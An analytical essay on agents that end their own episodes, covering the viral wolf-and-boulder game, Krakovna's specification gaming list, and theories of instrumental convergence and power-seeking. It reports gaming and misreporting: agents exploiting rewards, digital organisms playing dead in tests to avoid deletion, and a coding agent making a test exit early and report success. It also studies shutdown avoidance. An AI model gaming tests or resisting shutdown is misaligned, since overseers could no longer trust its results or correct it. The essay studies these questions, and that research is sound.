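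### The wolf and the boulder

The wolf story reached English readers through ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. It summarises an article by the Chinese outlet AI Era about a simple game that had gone viral. The wolf's task was to catch sheep, with these rewards:

- +10 for catching a sheep;
- −1 for running into a rock;
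- −0.1 for each second of delay in catching a sheep.

The designers trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations and found that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a boulder, which ended its life but lost fewer points than an unsuccessful chase.

The reward values in this press story come from the ChinAI newsletter's summary of a news article, not from a paper or the game's code, but they are consistent with the behaviour. The penalty for hitting a rock equals the penalty for ten seconds of chasing, so a wolf that expects to chase for longer than that without a catch scores better by crashing at once. ChinAI gives no time limit for a round, so the table assumes 60 seconds. It also assumes that a round ends with the first catch and that rewards are not discounted.

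| What the wolf does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Runs into a boulder after 2 seconds | −1.2 |
| Chases for 60 seconds and catches nothing | −6 |
| Catches a sheep after 20 seconds | +8 |

On these figures, a wolf that catches a sheep in more than about 34% of its rounds should hunt, and a less successful one should crash. A wolf early in training would probably catch sheep much less often than that. Once it crashed regularly, it would also get little practice at hunting, which could keep it from learning that hunting can earn a higher score.

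One of the designers, known as Sdust, gave a similar explanation in a video, saying that the main problem was too few training iterations. The wolf began to improve when the designers increased the number, and eventually learned to catch sheep. ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards. If there was none, the crashes were a false optimum rather than deliberate self-termination.

Many posts about the story on the social network Weibo compared the wolf to burnt-out workers. One person described the wolves as temporary staff losing their youth by the second, the sheep as promotions and bonuses they would never get, and the boulder as *tangping*, or "lying flat", the choice to stop striving. Others questioned the rewards. ChinAI's account includes both an undertrained wolf and one that trained for longer and went back to hunting. The comparison with burnout fits only the undertrained wolf, which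 had little chance of catching a sheep.

### Counting cases on a public list

Neither story appears in a copy, saved in April 2024, of *Specification Gaming Examples*, the best-known collection of behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started this public list in 2018. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported in *Specification gaming* that it had about 60 examples, drawn from earlier lists and from contributions. The 2024 copy has 62.

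Three entries clearly describe a program that lets its character die on purpose, and five clearly describe one that prolongs a run or delays its own removal.

| Entry | What the program does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dying to Teleport | Dies in Bubble Bobble to reach the respawn point | Death |
| Qbert - cliff | Lures an enemy off a cliff and earns an extra life | Death |
| Road Runner | Dies on Level 1 | Death |
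| Tetris pass | Pauses the game indefinitely | Prolonging |
| Go pass | Passes forever when passing is allowed | Prolonging |
| Montezuma's Revenge - room | Stays in the treasure room collecting points | Prolonging |
| Boat race | Circles the same targets instead of finishing | Prolonging |
| Playing dumb | Digital organisms play dead in a test so that the experimenter won't delete them | Prolonging |

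None of the three deaths ends the game, and none is an escape case. Only the Road Runner agent learned by reinforcement learning. PlayFun searched for good moves in Bubble Bobble, and an evolution strategy produced the Q*bert player. The Q*bert entry could count as an example of both deliberate death and prolonging the game, because in its description the player repeats the trick forever.

Other entries are harder to classify. In one strategy game, the selection process was more likely to "kill" programs that lost, and several evolved ways to crash the game, which ended the run but helped them survive selection. A tic-tac-toe program made moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. A pinball player nudged the table so that the ball passed over a high-scoring switch again and again, and an agent in the game Elevator Action stayed on the first floor killing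 the same enemy for small rewards. Whether these last two were prolonging their games or just repeating a rewarded action is a matter of judgement.

Like the crashes, a coding agent's ending a test early may not be self-termination. An agent that makes a test program exit early and report success has ended the test, but it has ended its own episode only if the episode stops there too. Even then, the act is self-termination only if the agent learned it because stopping raised its return.

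The count of three against five can't show how often trained agents do either thing. Calculating a rate would require the number of agents trained in comparable tasks, including those that did nothing odd, and nobody has collected that. People submit cases because they are funny or striking, and they rarely submit ordinary failures. A commenter on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an online discussion of the collection, noted that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions, so the collection's growth partly reflects publicity. Krakovna includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor, a rule that might exclude the wolf. Irpan adds that researchers get negative results most often but find it hard to write a story around them.

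Even the ratio between the two groups is uninformative, because people may report one kind of behaviour more readily than the other. Suppose 1,000 agents learned to stall and 30 learned to die. If people reported one in 200 of the stalling agents and one in 10 of the dying ones, the collection would hold five of the first and three of the second, as it does, even though stalling was more than 30 times as common. With different reporting habits, the same counts could just as easily arise if dying were far more common.

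The entries are not independent either. PlayFun accounts for three of the 62: the death in Bubble Bobble, the pause in Tetris, and a hockey game in which it made an opposing player disappear. The sources vary in quality, from research papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and a comment on a web forum. The most recent dated case is from 2021, so the 2024 copy does not cover the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026.

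The entries can establish that a behaviour is possible, provided the original source supports the description. One well-documented case is better evidence of this than several vague ones.

### From replaying a level to avoiding a loss

The explanation for the Road Runner agent's behavior changed in retelling. According to the Road Runner entry, the agent kills itself as Level 1 is ending "to avoid losing in level 2". Saunders and colleagues, who trained the agent, explained that it scored more by repeating part of Level 1 than by going on to Level 2, which it played badly.

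Both versions describe the same behavior and explain it partly by Level 2, since an agent that was good at Level 2 would have had less reason to stay in Level 1. They differ on what the agent gained by dying. The shorter version's phrase "to avoid losing" makes a restart case sound like an escape case, because it suggests that the agent foresaw a defeat and dreaded it enough to kill itself first. The researchers' explanation requires only that the agent could earn more points by replaying part of Level 1 than by attempting Level 2, and both amounts can be positive. For example, if the agent could earn 1,000 points by replaying or 400 by attempting Level 2 in the same time, it would die to earn the extra points, even though it had no loss to escape.

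It also makes the behaviour harder to understand. The agent loses a life when it dies on Level 1, so an agent trying to avoid losing lives would gain nothing by dying there to avoid dying later.

An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by raising the points available in Level 2 while leaving it just as dangerous. If the 400 points became 1,500, an agent that compares scores should learn to go on to Level 2, while an agent that dies to avoid defeat should keep dying on Level 1.

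The entry links to a blog post about the research rather than to the paper, so the change may have begun in the research blog post. Krakovna also shortens some descriptions to fit a common format, and one sentence leaves little room to explain the replayed points. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post from November 2018, copied the collection's sentence word for word but without the game's name. Readers of the 2018 post would learn only that some agent had killed itself to avoid losing, unless they followed its pointer to the spreadsheet, where the entry names the game and links to its source.

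The entry on the 1998 bicycle experiment also changed in retelling, as the Road Runner entry did. In the passage that Klassen quotes from the experiment, the agent rode in circles around its starting point. In the entry, which credits an earlier collection by the writer Gwern Branwen, it circles the goal. The flaw in the rewards is the same in both versions.

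## What the cases show about a survival drive

The public list cannot show how often trained agents seek death or avoid it. But even one well-documented case of self-termination can help explain why other agents avoid death, because both behaviours come from the same kind of training.

### The argument in steps

People who cite self-terminating agents as evidence against a survival drive rely on a short argument:

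1. The same learning method produces agents that avoid termination under some rewards and seek it under others.
2. An agent with a survival drive would keep avoiding termination when the rewards changed, even if that lowered its return.
3. Agents that avoid termination under favourable rewards therefore need no survival drive to do so, and avoidance alone is no evidence of one.

The table shows how well each kind of case supports the two premises.

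| Case | Does behaviour change with the rewards? | Would a survival drive keep the agent from dying? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Yes, in the theorems of Martin and colleagues; very probably, in the three-state DERAIL task | Yes, if it is strong enough, because the agent gives up every later step |
| Restart | Probably, in Road Runner, where a large penalty made deaths much rarer | Not necessarily, because the agent goes on playing |
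| Payout | Probably, in Q*bert, though without a direct test | Only if dying costs the agent later play, and in Q*bert the extra life makes up for the lost one |

The escape cases support the argument best. The theorems describe an idealised agent, but the imitation learning programs in DERAIL had to learn, and their behaviour matched the apparent bias of their rewards.

Restart cases are weaker evidence that an agent lacks a survival drive, because death does not stop the agent from collecting reward. The Road Runner agent loses a spare life and plays on, and PlayFun keeps running after its character dies in Bubble Bobble. Similarly, resigning a lost chess game to start another does not show that a player lacks a will to live. An agent with a strong survival drive could also use the Road Runner exploit, as long as it kept a life in reserve, so using the exploit does not show whether an agent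 has such a drive.

The deaths that researchers have watched most closely, in Road Runner and Q*bert, are of little use to the argument. The more useful escape cases come mainly from theorems, the pendulum calculation and a three-state task.

When an agent's rewards make staying alive the best policy, its avoidance of termination isn't evidence for or against a survival drive, because the agent would avoid termination with or without one. An observer who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think so after seeing the agent avoid termination.

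### How strong a drive the cases rule out

An agent with a weak survival drive might still end its episode. If the walker that loses 0.3 at every step also had a preference for continuing equivalent to a reward of 0.2 a step, it would still lose 0.1 a step overall, so it would still fall. Its fall shows only that any such preference is worth less than 0.3 a step.

An experimenter could measure a preference for continuing by raising the alive bonus a little at a time and retraining the walker at each level. A walker that only maximizes its return should stop falling when the bonus passes 0.3. A walker that stopped at 0.25 would be behaving as if continuing were worth an extra 0.05 per step.

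The measurement would need a task that is easy to learn. A walker that never learns to stay up efficiently might keep falling at a bonus of 0.4 even if it prefers to continue. The three-state task avoids this problem, and Freire and colleagues used it to compare programs with opposite biases. But they did not vary the size of the bias, so their results don't show where the behaviour switches.

### Survival as a means to other goals

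Many predictions that AI systems will resist shutdown rest on instrumental convergence rather than a survival drive. Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for most final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) illustrates it with a remark from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." On this view, a coffee-fetching robot protects itself so that it can fetch the coffee.

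In an early statement of the idea, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have several "drives", including one towards self-protection. He used the word to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The self-protection drive differs from a survival drive because Omohundro derives it from the pursuit of goals.

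If survival is only a means to an agent's goals, the agent should give it up when ending the episode serves those goals better. A walker that falls to avoid further penalties is then doing what instrumental convergence predicts. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives another example, in which the less capable of two AI systems with the same goals may destroy itself so that the other can pursue them. This would be a better test of a survival drive than an escape from penalties, because the system would give up its existence while much could still be done to advance its goals.

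Omohundro's claim that self-protection will be present unless explicitly counteracted is too strong if applied literally to small trained agents. A penalty on effort isn't meant to counteract a walker's self-protection, but a large enough one does. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because his claim is about sufficiently advanced systems and a walker isn't one. It does show that a tendency towards self-protection can disappear by accident.

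Tarsney states more precisely when survival is useful. In his simplest definition, one option gives an agent more power than another if it leaves open every possibility the other does and at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the option with more power. Survival gives an agent more power than death if a survivor could bring about whatever would follow its death by doing nothing.

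Suppose death leads to outcome A, while a survivor can bring about A, B or C. If the agent's goals are random and no two outcomes are equally good, it prefers B or C two times in three, so it survives. Otherwise it prefers A, which it can get either way, so it picks at random between dying and surviving. Overall it chooses survival five times in six.

The assumption about doing nothing fails in an escape case. A pendulum that hangs still keeps receiving a penalty for its tilt, and a walker may be penalized for standing still, so neither can get the zero reward that follows the end of an episode by staying inactive. An experimenter could restore Tarsney's condition by giving the walker a rest action that carries no penalty and lasts until the time limit. A walker that understood this option would have no reason to fall, because resting would also avoid all further penalties.

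Restart cases fit the definition in an unexpected way, because dying can open up options. The Road Runner agent can replay part of Level 1 only by dying. Tarsney also acknowledges that real choices are rarely so simple, since most actions close off some possibilities while keeping others open.

### Shutdown and nine other outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning. They model an environment as a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and treat shutdown as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. To find what "most" reward functions favour, they consider every way of assigning one set of rewards to the states.

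They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best return available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

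Their Corollary 6.14 concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, so that only where they end up matters. It shows that, for any given state, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to end up there. An agent can pass through most states on its way elsewhere, but it cannot leave shutdown, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. The researchers illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a player about to run into a ghost can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by turning away but only one by carrying on.

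Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten lasting outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If all ten values come independently from the same distribution, each outcome, including shutdown, is best one time in ten. The agent usually avoids shutdown because it has nine alternatives. This is very different from a preference for survival, since the agent avoids each of the other outcomes just as often.

The researchers also show that seeking power is not best for every agent. In one environment they describe, where rewards are drawn uniformly and independently, the action that leads to more power is the better choice for only a third of reward functions.

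The odds change if shutdown always has a value of 0, as it does for a learner that counts nothing after a terminal state. Suppose the other nine values spread evenly from −1 to 1. Shutdown is then best only if all nine are negative, which has a probability of

(1/2)⁹ = 1/512

A penalty for each step of operation lowers all nine values and leaves the value of shutdown at 0. The table shows how quickly this changes the result.

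| Change to the reward for each step in operation | Range of the other nine values | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% |
| None | −1 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Charge of 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Charge of 0.8 | −1.8 to 0.2 | 39% |
| Charge of 1 | −2 to 0 | 100% |

The last row is consistent with the theorem. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and the other nine outcomes are worth −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −0.9. Shuffling these values at random among the outcomes would give shutdown the 0 only one time in ten, as the theorem implies. The other nine times, the agent would receive a negative reward at each step after shutdown. Ordinary training with a terminal state never gives such rewards, so it cannot produce most of the reward functions the theorem counts here.

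### Which assumption fits trained agents

The break-even rule applies directly to the agents in the reported cases because their designers chose the rewards or the formula that generates them, so there is no need to assume random values. Assuming random values is useful for predicting the behaviour of systems whose goals nobody knows yet, though philosophers disagree about how much this assumption can show.

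Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent with random desires has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act out of n. With ten acts this minimum is 1/512, which is also the chance that the agent chooses shutdown when shutdown's value is fixed at the middle of the range. The figures match because the agent chooses an act whose value is always average only when every alternative is below average, whereas it sometimes chooses an act with a variable value because that value is very high. Fixing shutdown's value at 0 and spreading the other values evenly around it is therefore the least favourable case for shutdown that Gallow's conditions allow or, strictly, the limit of such cases.

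Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that allow more choices later. But neither of these is a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and only one takes the safe option in the first round. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore have a ten-in-eleven chance of starting with roulette.

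Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they treat outcomes differently. Tarsney's argument requires that death and inactive survival can lead to the same outcome. Gallow allows the agent to care about the difference between them, so each act has its own consequences. An agent penalized for every step it operates is closer to Gallow's model in this respect, because it gets a different return from standing still than from having fallen.

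Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the result of Turner and colleagues depends on how one counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between these states, each of which represents a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. If 90 dream states replaced shutdown in the ten-outcome example, and the values of all 99 outcomes came from the same distribution, the best outcome would be in Dreamland 10 times in 11.

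Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply but points out that it undermines the original argument. If 90 dream states should count as roughly one outcome, the number of states an agent can reach by staying on is only weak evidence of whether it will avoid shutdown.

He also objects that an agent acts only on the values it actually has. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Most ways of rearranging those values among the states would favour staying on, but they describe other possible agents. Turner and colleagues present their result as what to expect from an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known about it. They add that people do know more, since designers usually try to specify good rewards,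 though they warn that this may be hard.

The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures whose choices can shift to different outcomes when a parameter, such as the reward function, changes. The first premise of the argument from self-termination is that changing the rewards redirects the same learning method from avoiding termination to seeking it. This flexibility counts against a fixed survival drive, which would have to persist under all settings of the parameter. The paper derives a tendency to stay alive from the same flexibility, but that tendency only has to hold under most settings.

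Poor exploration also makes self-termination more likely. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they describe an agent that does not know how to reach some of the states open to it. If an agent in the ten-outcome example had found only three of the nine alternatives to shutdown, with values spread from −1 to 1, shutdown would look best one time in eight instead of one in 512. Poor exploration probably had this effect on the wolf that ran into the boulder.

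The example's assumption that ending has a fixed value of 0 fits ordinary training best. The assumption that the other values are independent and centred on zero fits less well, because control costs lower all of them together and alive bonuses raise all of them together. Whether a trained agent avoids ending its episode therefore depends mostly on the size of these costs and bonuses, and much less on how many options it has. Thornley's theorems on shutdown also leave open whether an agent will avoid shutdown or seek it.

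We have more reason to expect a future system with unknown goals to avoid shutdown if those goals concern the outside world than if it is penalized for each moment it runs. A system whose goal is to build something usually needs to keep running until it finishes. But this assumes the system has that kind of goal, and Gallow grants that training a system for a particular task might make some goals much more likely than others.

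### The agents that designers keep

Designers rarely want a walker that falls over or a simulated car that leaves the road, so they add alive bonuses, change reward formulas, or discard the agent and start again. Suppose 500 of 1,000 trained agents end their episodes early and the other 500 persist. If designers discard 475 of the early finishers and keep all the other agents, about 95% of the remaining 525 persist. Someone who saw only those 525 might conclude that trained agents naturally try to survive.

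Designers keep agents whose episodes end when the designers want. In walking and driving tasks that usually means late, but this selection does not always favour persistence. Designers of robot arms also discard agents that collect rewards indefinitely and never complete the task.

Whether selection could produce a real survival drive depends on what varies among the agents. If designers only choose between reward functions, they end up with agents that get more reward by continuing, and those agents should still end their episodes if someone reverses the rewards and retrains them. But suppose many agents train on the same rewards, and some acquire a tendency to continue even when it slightly lowers their reward. If designers repeatedly keep and copy the agents that continue, that tendency could spread without being rewarded. The digital organisms on Krakovna's list that played dead show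 that selection can favour behaviour that keeps a program in the population.

The self-termination cases provide little evidence about whether selecting agents for persistence could produce a survival drive, because each agent came from a single course of training. A test would need to select one group of agents for persistence and another at random over several generations, then give both groups a task in which ending the episode early earns a higher return.

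### Agents without a concept of their own end

Another limitation is that most of these agents are very simple. The pendulum's controller is a single number, so it cannot represent its own end or want to prevent it. Such a controller has no attachment to life to overcome when it ends its episode, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that might have one.

The same limitation applies to agents that avoid termination. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent does not need an explicit representation of death to reason about it effectively. A program that skilfully avoids every fatal move may therefore, like the pendulum, have no notion of death.

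Unlike the falling walkers, a language model trained on text about people dying and programs being switched off can describe its own shutdown and make plans about it. The walkers therefore cannot show whether such a model would value staying in operation for its own sake. A more relevant experiment would give the model a task that another copy could finish better, and test whether it hands the task over when doing so means being shut down. The experimenter would also have to rule out simpler reasons for refusing, such as doubt that the other copy would do the work.

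### Habits that might outlast their rewards

An agent that learned to stay alive only because doing so earned rewards might keep trying to stay alive after the rewards stopped. In a related failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that works well in training but leads to the wrong behavior in new situations. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was later placed where keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and kept collecting keys, even though keys had been useful only for opening chests.

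Staying alive could become a goal in the same way. In most tasks an agent must survive to earn any reward, so it has little chance to learn the difference between valuing survival and valuing what survival makes possible. Thorstad doubts that misgeneralization will remain as severe in more capable systems, because they train on a much broader range of situations. He also notes that many of the known examples involve very simple agents. Broad training would help prevent a survival goal only if it included situations in which ending the episode was the better choice.

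The agents in the reported cases of self-termination learned under rewards that already favoured death, so they had no earlier habit of survival to lose. These cases therefore do not test for such a habit.

In a fairer test, the experimenter would first train an agent for a long time on tasks that reward survival, then let it continue learning in a task where ending the episode gives a higher return. A second agent would learn an equally firm habit unrelated to survival, such as keeping to the left side of a room, and then have to unlearn it. If both habits faded at the same rate, survival would look like any other learned behaviour. If the survival habit lasted much longer, even after the agent had repeatedly experienced the higher return from ending, that would be evidence of a preference for survival that no longer depended on reward.
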